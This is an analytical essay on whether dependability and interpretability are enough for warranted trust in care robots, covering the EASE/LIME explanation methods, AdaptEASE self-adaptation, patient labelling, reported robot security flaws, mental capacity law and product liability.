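For a partial dependence plot, the software takes every configuration in a sample, sets the robot's speed to 40 centimetres a second, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the classifier's forecasts. It then does the same for 50, 60 and so on. In symbols, if $\hat f$ is the classifier, $x_S$ is the factor of interest and $X_C$ stands for all the others, the plot shows

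$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

The best speeds were between 75 and 85 centimetres a second, and the forecasts became much worse below 50 or above 85. Low speeds make the mission take longer. If the robot has to cover 200 metres, it needs 500 seconds at 40 centimetres a second and 235 at 85. Above 85, it may leave the patient behind and lose time waiting for her. At speeds between 60 and 70, battery charge hardly mattered as long as it was at least 11.5 volts.

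The two patient factors with the most influence were free will and health. Bersani and colleagues plotted them together, with these average forecasts of success:

| | Healthy | Sick | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Nominal | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Inattentive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Focused and nominal patients do equally well, so ignoring one suggestion in 20 evidently isn't enough to ruin a mission. Missions with inattentive patients almost always fail.

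Based on the table, a nurse could predict the outcome without a computer by expecting failure if the patient is inattentive or unsteady and success otherwise. If all nine combinations are equally common, this rule would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 95% for the classifier. The classifier's 11-point advantage presumably comes mostly from also using the robot's speed and battery and the doctor's position.

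The table also shows how a plot of a single factor can mislead. The average forecast for healthy patients is about 0.5, but no healthy patient in the table has a forecast near 0.5. The forecast is 0.75 for those who pay attention and 0.01 for those who don't. The average also depends on the sample. A third of these simulated patients were inattentive, and in a ward where only 5% were, the average would be about 0.71.

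A related problem is that the software ignores correlations between the factors it combines. On a real ward, unsteady patients are more likely to be elderly, and batteries are more likely to be low late in the day, when the doctor may also be somewhere else. The plots give equal weight to combinations that occur in the hospital every day and ones that never occur there.

Bersani and colleagues write that the interpretation of the plots "is causal". This is reasonable inside the simulation, because they drew every factor at random and independently of the rest, much as a randomised trial assigns treatments. A faster robot therefore causes more simulated missions to succeed, to the extent that the classifier reproduces the model.

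A faster robot might not have the same effect on a real ward. A patient might find a robot alarming at 85 centimetres a second and refuse to follow it. The simulation can't reveal this, however many times it runs, because the modelled patient's willingness to walk depends on her profile and not on what the robot does.

### One forecast explained

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a single forecast by imitating the classifier in the neighbourhood of one configuration. It makes many slightly altered copies of the configuration, perhaps with a faster robot or a sick patient, and records the classifier's forecast for each. It then fits a simple model to those forecasts, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. Formally, for a configuration $x$ it chooses

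$$g^*(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The set $G$ contains simple models, such as weighted sums of the factors. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier $\hat f$, and $\pi_x$ gives the closest copies the most influence. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The weights in the chosen model are the explanation.

Bersani and colleagues demonstrate their approach with an elderly, healthy, nominal patient and a robot that drives at 40 centimetres a second on 12.2 volts. The predicted probability of success was 0.028. In the LIME explanation, the main reason was the robot's low speed, with a weight of 0.35 towards failure, while the patient's health and free will counted in favour of success. When the researchers raised the speed to 85 centimetres a second, the prediction rose to 0.969. Model checking also showed an improvement,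 with the probability of success between 0 and 0.1 for the slow robot and between 0.87 and 0.97 for the fast one.

This is the best result in the paper because the explanation identified something a supervisor could change, and the change also worked in the formal model. The researchers trained the classifier on verdicts, so 0.969 is its estimate of the chance that the configuration passes the threshold, not the chance that a mission succeeds. If the threshold were 0.8, a mission that succeeded 88% of the time should pass almost every check, and a good classifier would give it a number close to 1. A nurse who read that number as the patient's chance of arriving would be too optimistic.

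The weight of 0.35 is also easy to misread. It correctly ranks speed as the main problem but understates how much fixing it would help. A faster robot raised the prediction by 0.94, but a supervisor might expect from the weight a rise of only about 0.35, to just under 0.4. The gap probably arises partly because LIME fits a single weight to all the copies, including those with inattentive patients, who fail at any speed.

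LIME also divided the speeds into bands and put the fast robot in the band above 82.65 centimetres a second. A robot driving at 100 is in the same band, so the explanation can't distinguish between the two speeds, although the partial dependence plot shows that forecasts get worse above 85.

More seriously, LIME's explanations can be unstable. LIME alters the copies at random, so a second run on the same forecast may produce different weights, and perhaps a different main reason if two factors are close. The result also depends on the width of the neighbourhood the engineer chooses. Suppose the forecast is close to zero at every speed up to 50 and then climbs steeply. For a robot driving at 40, a narrow neighbourhood from 35 to 45 would give speed almost no weight, while a wide one from 30 to 80 would make it the main reason. Each explanation would be accurate for its own neighbourhood, but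 the supervisor would see only one.

The paper doesn't report how much LIME's weights varied from run to run. A hospital could measure this by repeating each explanation 20 times, then show a reason only if it came first nearly every time.

Trying out changes may be more useful than weights to a supervisor who wants to know what to do. The classifier can test every whole-number speed from 30 to 100 in about five milliseconds. The software could then display "expected to fail at 40, expected to succeed between 70 and 85", which avoids the problem with weights and shows the supervisor which speeds to choose. Bersani and colleagues recommend confirming any suggestion with the model checker, which limits the slow checks to the few configurations that look promising.

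### Letting the robot change its own settings

In EASE, a person reads the explanation and decides whether to act on it. *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, AdaptEASE, that makes changes itself. If the forecast is poor, the software searches for different settings that balance the team's performance against the comfort of the people involved, and the robot adopts them immediately. The model checker verifies the change separately, without delaying the mission.

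The researchers tested AdaptEASE on 1,000 configurations of a healthcare mission. According to the fast predictions, the new settings improved performance by a statistically significant amount. The model checker confirmed an improvement for 75% of the optimised configurations.

For the other quarter, the robot would have changed its behaviour during a mission for no confirmed benefit, and the hospital might find out only afterwards. This result is weaker than the classifier's 95% accuracy in the 2023 paper might suggest. The two figures measure different things, but searching for settings that the classifier approves also tends to pick out its mistakes. Suppose a patient's condition is so difficult that only five of 100 possible settings would work. With the 2023 error rates, the classifier would approve nearly all of those five, along with about four of the 95 that wouldn't work. Almost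 half of the approved settings would therefore fail, even though the classifier would classify about 96 of the 100 correctly.

The software seems to optimise something narrower than comfort. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, cites AdaptEASE for the objectives of raising the probability of success and lowering people's fatigue. Fatigue matters to a patient, but a rested patient can still be frightened, in pain or annoyed at being hurried.

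The two objectives can conflict, and Benecchi and colleagues use an evolutionary search to find settings where improving one would worsen the other. One setting might give a 96% chance of success and leave the patient at a fatigue of 0.6, while another gives 91% and a fatigue of 0.4. The search doesn't choose between them, so someone at the hospital would have to decide beforehand which the robot should use.

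The software can change the robot's speed, the distances at which it stops and starts, and the fatigue level at which it tells the patient to rest, which can range from 0.5 to 0.8. The controllable settings also include the walking speeds of the patient and the doctor. A robot can ask someone to walk faster, but it can't set her speed to 90 centimetres a second. If she doesn't speed up, the prediction that justified the change no longer applies. A cautious hospital would fix the fatigue limit and let the software adjust only the robot's speed and distances.

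Benecchi and colleagues started from configurations in which the mission did not have a 90% chance of success and asked the software to find settings that did. Of 100 attempts, 50 failed. They consider it worse to approve a bad change than to reject a good one, since a bad change could, for example, cause the robot's battery to run out and leave the patient unattended.

When the model checker shows that a change didn't work, the software generates 50 new configurations close to the failed one, has the model checker evaluate them, and retrains the predictor with the results. LIME also identifies the factors that most influenced the wrong prediction, and the software varies those the most when it generates the new configurations.

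With the model checker as the reference, this raised the success rate by 11.3 percentage points, which would bring it from 50% to about 61%. Choosing the new configurations at random from the same neighbourhood raised the rate by 10 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra data near the mistake, and the explanations added little.

The repairs will usually help the next patient rather than the current one. The model checker took about 16 seconds per configuration in this study, much less than the 436 seconds in 2023, though on a different computer. Checking 50 configurations one after another would still take almost 14 minutes, and the missions had time limits of 250 to 700, presumably in seconds.

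### The distance from the model to the ward

An explanation from EASE relies on three approximations: the formal model approximates the ward, the classifier approximates the formal model, and LIME approximates the classifier around one configuration. The 95% accuracy measures only how well the classifier matches the formal model. Even a perfect classifier would reproduce every mistake in the formal model, such as omissions like those Webster and colleagues found in their own model.

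The Milan researchers have also tested that first step. In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) compared the model's estimates with missions carried out by a real mobile robot, and adjusted the battery equations to fit that robot. Where necessary, they used virtual people controlled by a human operator. This is a good way to check driving times and battery life, but it is less informative about whether a patient follows the robot, because an operator at a computer is not ill, lost or worried about test results.

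Benecchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They judge the predictor against the model checker, which they treat as the truth and assume is accurate enough, and say that they do not address differences between the model checker and the real system. They suggest that a hospital could reduce these differences by continually updating the model with observations from the ward.

Some of this would be easy. The model assumes that a nominal patient follows 95% of the robot's suggestions, or about 190 out of 200. If the robot's log showed that such patients had followed only 170, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital would know that the forecasts used the wrong rate. It could then correct the rate and rerun the simulations, which would take about five days for 1,000 configurations at 436 seconds each.

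Bersani and colleagues point out that sampling configurations at random works well when success and failure are both common, but that rare events need a more directed search, which they left for later work. Random sampling is therefore suitable for finding which missions run late, but it could easily miss an unusual combination of factors that leads to a serious failure. They also acknowledge that they studied only one example and that larger models may take too long to check.

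### Blaming the patient

An explanation can only include factors that are in the model. The model includes the patient's free will but not the robot's speaker or its volume. If a patient stays in her chair because the speaker is broken, the explanation given to the supervisor would be that the mission is likely to fail because the patient is inattentive.

In the first paper on EASE, by Bersani and colleagues, LIME identified the patient's "disobedient" profile as the main reason for a predicted failure, with a weight of 0.56. The group's later paper illustrates the method with the same weight but calls the patient "inattentive". The choice of label matters because the mathematics doesn't distinguish a defiant patient from a distracted one, or from one who is deaf or doesn't understand the language the robot speaks.

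A more accurate label would describe what the robot observed, such as "followed four of the last ten prompts". A nurse who read that might try to find out why, whereas "inattentive" suggests the reason is already known.

Somebody also has to assign the label before the classifier can use it, because the robot can measure its own speed and battery charge but has no sensor for free will. If a nurse enters "nominal" for a healthy patient whose behaviour fits the model's "inattentive" profile, the average forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.75. The classifier's accuracy in the evaluation doesn't account for this kind of error, because the researchers set every patient's profile themselves, so it was always correct.

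Forecasts as low as 0.01 could also affect who gets help. A hospital that wanted its robot to have a good record might stop offering it to patients whose label leads to a low forecast. If a porter walked with them instead, this would do no harm and would probably be better for them. But if the robot had replaced the porter, the patients who most needed an escort would have none.

### What the evaluation left out

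Bersani and colleagues want EASE to build better trust, but their 2023 evaluation didn't measure anybody's trust. They tested which classifier was the most accurate, what resources it needed to run, and what kinds of explanation it could produce. No doctor, nurse or patient read any of the explanations. In their first paper, they list how to measure the quality of explanations as an open question.

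The explanations would need work before a nurse could use them. One line in the paper's example reads "2253.50 < doctor_x <= 3062.50", which means the doctor is between about 22 and 31 metres along the ward. In the paper, this output is meant for operators and designers, who could learn to read it. For anyone else, software would have to turn it into a sentence such as "the robot is too slow to finish in time".

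A LIME explanation, even in plain words, describes what influenced the classifier's forecast but doesn't show whether the forecast is right. If the classifier wrongly predicts that a mission will succeed, the explanation might be that the patient is healthy and the robot is fast, both of which could be true.

Researchers could test this fairly easily with the existing data. They could show supervisors the 13 configurations that the classifier wrongly predicted would succeed, mixed with configurations it predicted correctly, and let them send a porter instead of the robot whenever they had doubts. Half of the supervisors would see the forecasts with explanations, and half would see only the forecasts. If the explanations were useful, the supervisors who saw them would send a porter more often for the 13 misclassified missions, but not for the missions correctly predicted to succeed.

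## Whether dependability and interpretability are enough for trust

The Milan group tested EASE without measuring anyone's trust, so the step from a dependable, interpretable robot to a trusted one still depends on an argument. It has four premises:

1. People in wards and homes must depend on robots that could harm them.
2. Trust is good only when it matches trustworthiness.
3. A robot that engineers have shown to be dependable deserves trust for the tasks their evidence covers.
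4. Interpretable behaviour lets people see when that evidence applies.

If all four premises are true, dependability and interpretability together give people warranted trust, meaning trust they have good reason for. Bersani and colleagues don't set the argument out this way, but their proposal needs something like it. Each premise is partly right, and the third has the most serious problems.

### Doing without trust

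The first premise might not apply if a hospital had someone watch the robot, or made the robot too weak to hurt anyone. Continuous watching would save no staff time, because a nurse who walks beside the escort robot for ten minutes could escort the patient herself.

Supervision is much cheaper if supervisors step in only when a robot calls for help. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots, and each needs three minutes of help for every 100 minutes it works. A single supervisor would be busy 60% of the time, so about 60% of calls would have to wait. According to a standard queueing formula, 14% of calls would have to wait if two supervisors shared them, and under 3% if three did. Three supervisors for 20 robots might well be worth the cost.

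A robot can call for help only with problems it detects, so the hospital still has to trust it to recognise them, which may be the hardest part of its job.

The Robot Report suggests leaving the whole job to workers, who would steer humanoids in homes and eldercare facilities from miles away. This would spare workers the journey but probably save little labor, since steering one robot is likely to take a person's full attention. The patient would depend on the worker and the internet connection, and a stranger could see into the room through the robot's camera.

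Limiting a robot's force works better for some jobs than others. A dressing robot can do most of its work with less than the 35 newtons that Rafiq and colleagues treated as hazardous, although even a gentle pull can hurt a stiff shoulder. A robot with a handrail needs much more force. Holding up just a third of the weight of a 70-kilogram patient takes about 230 newtons, and a robot that can push that hard can also knock someone over.

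Staffing also affects whether patients "must" depend on a robot. The patient who needs the bathroom at three in the morning depends on it because no nurse is free. If the hospital bought robots to cut its night staff, its own decision made the first premise true, and patients could reasonably object to that decision before anyone asks them to trust the robot.

The first premise therefore holds for fewer jobs than it seems to, only those that need enough force to hurt someone or that happen when nobody is close enough to step in. These include the handrail and cardigan examples. Patients don't depend much on a robot that carries linen, provided it stops when someone is in the way.

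### Confidence beyond the evidence

The second premise may not hold for a frightened patient. If she stiffens and clutches the rail, she may be more likely to fall, so a nurse might make the walk safer by telling her that the robot is perfectly safe.

Some reassurance of this kind is compatible with the premise. Suppose the robot gets relaxed patients to the bathroom safely 99.9% of the time and tense patients 99.5% of the time. If a patient relaxes because she hears the first figure, that figure then applies to her, so her trust is calibrated. The difficulty arises only when the nurse claims more than the record of relaxed patients supports, such as that the robot is "perfectly safe."

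The usual reply is that a false assurance takes the decision away from the patient. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court case, an obstetrician did not tell a woman with diabetes about a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The nurse's assurance has the same fault as the obstetrician's silence, because it works by keeping the patient from asking for something else.

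The judgment concerned medical treatment, which may not include a walk to the bathroom. It also allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But a nurse who wants a patient to relax can usually reassure her honestly, by walking the first few metres with her or slowing the robot down. If the patient says she'd rather not hear the numbers, leaving them out also respects her autonomy.

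The second premise is still too strict, because some overconfidence, like the porter's about the linen robot, doesn't change any decision. It should require only that trust be accurate enough that learning the truth wouldn't change the person's decision, and that other people not inflate her trust to get her to cooperate. With that change, the premise holds.

### Robots that work well and let strangers in

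In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures inside people's homes, and iRobot sent them to contractors who label images for training software. Workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including pictures of a woman on the toilet and of a child, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Nothing suggests that the robots cleaned poorly, so dependable performance may not be enough to make a home robot trustworthy.

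iRobot replied that the images came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer's data was involved. It also ended its contract with the labelling company, Scale AI. The agreements that testers passed to MIT Technology Review mentioned machine learning but never said explicitly that other people would look at the pictures. They also left one person to consent for everybody in the home, as Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out.

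A robot could have all five attributes of dependability, as Avižienis and colleagues define it, and still send pictures of the bathroom abroad. Their definition doesn't include confidentiality, which they treat as an attribute of security.

A robot that outsiders can take over isn't dependable, because integrity is one of the five attributes of dependability, but tests of how well it does its job won't reveal this. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medication and supplies in hospitals. The Record's *Five zero days affecting Aethon hospital autonomous robots patched* reports that an intruder could have disrupted deliveries of medication, obstructed lifts and filmed patients. ST Engineering, the company behind the robots, patched the flaws and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It also claimed that the robots' system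 didn't interact with any sensitive data, which is hard to reconcile with an intruder being able to film patients.

Homes are exposed in the same way. Early in 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and drawn floor plans of the homes. DJI says it had already found the problem in an internal review in late January, has since fixed it and found no evidence of misuse (DroneDJ, 2026, *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*).

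An attacker who takes over a humanoid robot could control its arms as well as its cameras. In September 2025, researchers published a way to take over several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. One infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering them in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Nine days after the researchers published their findings, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

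Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, took over a G1 by a new route in 2026. He warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the roughly 40-kilogram robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). This time Unitree fixed part of the problem within about two months of his report and paid him $5,000, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. But when he published his findings in August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed both flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

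Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the reports describes an intruder hurting a patient. But the flaws weaken the third premise, because the statistics behind it hold only if failures happen at random, one robot at a time. If 7,000 dressing robots each injured someone once in 10,000 assists, there would be fewer than one injury on an average morning. An intruder with access to the whole fleet could injure someone in every home on the same morning, and a record of 30,000 assists without an injury can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

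During a booked session with 1X's NEO, a stranger employed by 1X steers the robot and sees and hears through it, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains. SMARTmania describes several safeguards. The employee can't connect until the owner lets them in, rings of light on the robot's head change colour while they are connected, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture, though this wouldn't hide letters on a table. In a statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says it doesn't build profiles of owners or sell their data, and that owners can opt out of sharing it to improve the robot.

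These safeguards are much better than what iRobot's testers got, but they leave two difficulties. The first is that a buyer can't tell which evidence of reliability would apply to which chore. Tests of a learned policy don't measure how carefully an employee in a VR headset will move the robot's arm, and 1X had not specified which functions will work without help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

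The other difficulty is consent. An owner can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world. If a daughter buys a robot like this for her father, she may be the one who gives the operator access to his home, or she may use the robot to look around his bedroom from her office. He may be glad of this, but someone has to ask for his consent.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) offer one possible solution in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*. They argue that competence alone doesn't make a team member trustworthy for a task. Designers should also consider whether each member is willing to do it and whether outside factors, including permissions, allow it. Willingness is easiest to apply to people. For instance, someone may be happy to carry a light box alone but not with a robot.

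Permissions are more useful for the robot, because they let people rule out things it is able to do. For the dressing robot, the list might forbid storing video and forbid remote control unless the person being dressed agrees. Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their framework with two paired interviews and a focus group of five experts, using a search and rescue scenario, so it is a promising checklist with little evidence behind it yet. A written permission also will not stop an intruder unless the software enforces it.

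The third premise holds in a limited form. A robot with good evidence deserves trust to do the tasks the evidence covers, as long as it still runs the tested controller. Whether it should be allowed in the bedroom also depends on what it records and who receives the recordings.

### When the person can't use the explanation

The fourth premise holds only if someone receives the explanation, understands it and can act on it. People with advanced dementia, small children and visitors often can't. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, helps show where an explanation fails. Under the Act, a person making a decision must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. This test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to make one decision about a robot but not another.

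| Ability | Letting the robot put on the cardigan | Letting a remote operator in |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The robot is about to pull up a sleeve | A person somewhere else can see and hear the room |
| Retain | For a few seconds | Long enough to decide, though the session may outlast the memory of agreeing to it |
| Use or weigh | Whether being dressed is worth a sore shoulder | Whether the help is worth being watched |
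| Communicate | Holding out the arm or pulling it away | Probably words, or a sign that a carer knows how to read |

Someone with moderate dementia might manage everything in the first column but little in the second. Someone else would then have to decide about the operator in the person's best interests, and a relative isn't the right person to do so just because they pay for the robot. A person who can't make either decision can still pull their arm away, and the robot should stop when they do, whatever the relative has agreed to.

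The problem is simpler for visitors, who haven't been told what the robot's signals mean. The coloured rings on NEO's head are a good signal for an owner who has read the instructions, but a visiting neighbour won't know how to interpret them.

Little evidence comes from care settings. The experiments with medicine bottles, firefighting games and guide robots weren't designed to test children or people with dementia. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Building Trust in the Age of Human-Machine Interaction*, suggest that a healthcare robot's emotional responsiveness could influence trust more than insight into its algorithms. This suggestion is part of a conceptual model, and the numbers they use to compare healthcare with defence and education are hypothetical.

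If they are right, the fourth premise is even weaker, because a robot can sound kind and still have worn brakes. For example, Azdoufal, who had found the DJI flaw, asked a pocket-sized companion robot called Eilik whether their conversations were confidential, and it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." But he had found about 8.3 million of its users' conversations stored as readable text on servers that strangers could get into, along with almost 32,000 profiles relating to children. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* adds that outsiders could have replaced the robot's personality without its owner noticing. (TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) gives a higher count of 13 million conversations.) A seven-year-old would probably believe the robot's promise, even though an adult might not.

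In the same case, even people who understand a robot's explanations perfectly well could be misled, because an intruder who controls the robot's software may also control what it tells them. Explanations can therefore help people notice when a robot that hasn't been compromised faces a task it can't handle, but they offer little protection against a robot that an intruder controls.

The explanation needn't reach the patient if a nurse or relative can use it on the patient's behalf, as already happens with most hospital equipment. But the nurse or relative has to be there at the time, so the robot saves less supervision than it was supposed to.

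A better reply is to demand more of the robot. Suppose a robot starts a dangerous pull once in 2,000 assists, and people who understand what it is doing stop it in time in 80% of those cases. Trials with such people would find one injury in 10,000 assists. For someone who can't follow the explanations and doesn't react in time, the rate would be one in 2,000, five times as high. Trials with volunteers who know when to object therefore don't establish that the robot is dependable for people who can't follow its explanations.

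Interpretability still helps people who can act on it, usually the staff on a ward. Simple behaviour may help the person the robot is assisting more than any explanation. If the robot always stops when they pull back, they can learn that from using it, even if they couldn't put it into words.

### Leaving it to institutions

Most patients will never read a test report or a force log. They will walk with the robot because the hospital chose it and assume that someone competent has checked it. The University of Southampton research project *Trustworthy Human Robot Teams* distinguishes trust in the robot within a team from the trust that affected groups, such as patients, have in work done by robot-assisted teams. A patient's trust of the second kind could be well founded even if she knows nothing about robots. This fits the view, prompted by Baier, that trust in a robot is mostly trust in the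 people behind it.

Whether the trust is well founded depends on what the institutions check. The Romo has several security certificates, including one under a European standard for connected household devices, but DroneDJ doesn't make clear whether it had them before the flaw was discovered. Roombas also did well in independent tests. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that Consumer Reports ranked them the most private and secure robot vacuums it reviewed in 2021, and that a security firm Mozilla hired in 2022 found no problems with one model. Both assessments could have been right, because the pictures leaked from contractors' screens, which a test of the vacuum cleaner wouldn't cover.

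Hospitals are in a much stronger position than households. ST Engineering says a security company working for one of its customers found the TUG flaws. The US cybersecurity agency coordinated the response, and the health department (HHS) sent hospitals an alert, *ICS Advisory* (2022), that specified the affected versions. The Romo flaw, by contrast, became public because a man wanted to tinker with his vacuum cleaner for fun.

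Hospitals also have more influence over manufacturers than individual owners do. In August 2025 a pseudonymous researcher, bobdahacker, found that outsiders could control Pudu Robotics' service robots, which work in restaurants and hospitals. According to bobdahacker's *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, the company ignored emails until the researcher contacted its biggest customers. This is one person's account, but a restaurant chain plausibly gets a quicker reply than the owner of a single robot.

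Households can't tell a dressing robot that injures someone once in 10,000 assists from one that is ten times safer, but an insurer could. An insurer that covers 7,000 robots of one model, each used every morning, would expect about 256 injuries a year at the higher rate and 26 at the lower one. If each injury costs €20,000, the fair premium before the insurer's own costs is €730 a year for the worse robot and €73 for the better one. Buyers could compare these premiums without knowing anything about force limits. This works only if people report their injuries, though, and a bruise on someone with dementia may go unreported or be blamed on a fall.

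### Who is liable when the team fails

If the cuff breaks someone's thumb, the fault may lie with the company that trained the policy, the employee who was steering, or the relative who ignored an update. Law differs from country to country, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes part of this question easier to settle. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect unless the company proves otherwise.

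The directive also covers some of the security cases. A manufacturer can be liable for an injury caused by a faulty update, or by the lack of a security update it should have supplied. A breach of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim under the directive, so someone whose robot filmed them in the bath would have to rely on data protection law.

Product liability fits teams less well, because a team can fail without any part being clearly defective. Suppose the escort robot warns a nurse that a patient is exhausted, she doesn't respond, and the patient falls. The log records an ignored warning, and a court that looks only at that entry will blame the nurse. But if the robot sent her 200 warnings that shift and only four mattered, she had learned that 98% of them could wait. The manufacturer chose what triggers a warning, and the hospital decided how many patients she had.

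Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so remote operation makes it simpler to decide who is liable for an operator's carelessness. But it also makes it harder to establish who was in control when the sleeve tightened. Companies that offer remote help should therefore record every change of control, with the time, in a log that the operator can't edit.

Institutions can't replace dependability and interpretability, because they need both. A certifier needs test results, an insurer needs failure rates, and a court needs a record that an expert can read. These institutions use the evidence so that the public doesn't have to. Passengers don't need an explanation of a lift's brakes to trust it, because an inspector has examined it.

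The comparison with a lift suggests that a patient's own understanding matters less than Bersani and colleagues' argument implies, at least for a machine that does one task in a fixed setting. But a dressing robot with a learned policy has to handle new cloth and a slightly different shoulder every morning, with no inspector present, so the person being dressed, or someone beside them, still needs to be able to tell when something is going wrong.

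Institutions also add a person or company that has to answer for the result, which dependability and interpretability don't provide. A hospital can be dishonest or negligent about a robot with excellent test results and clear explanations, for example by cutting the maintenance budget or letting an operator connect without asking the patient. So even the repaired premises don't show that dependability and interpretability are enough for warranted trust. People also need control over who can see and steer the robot, and someone they can hold responsible when it hurts them.
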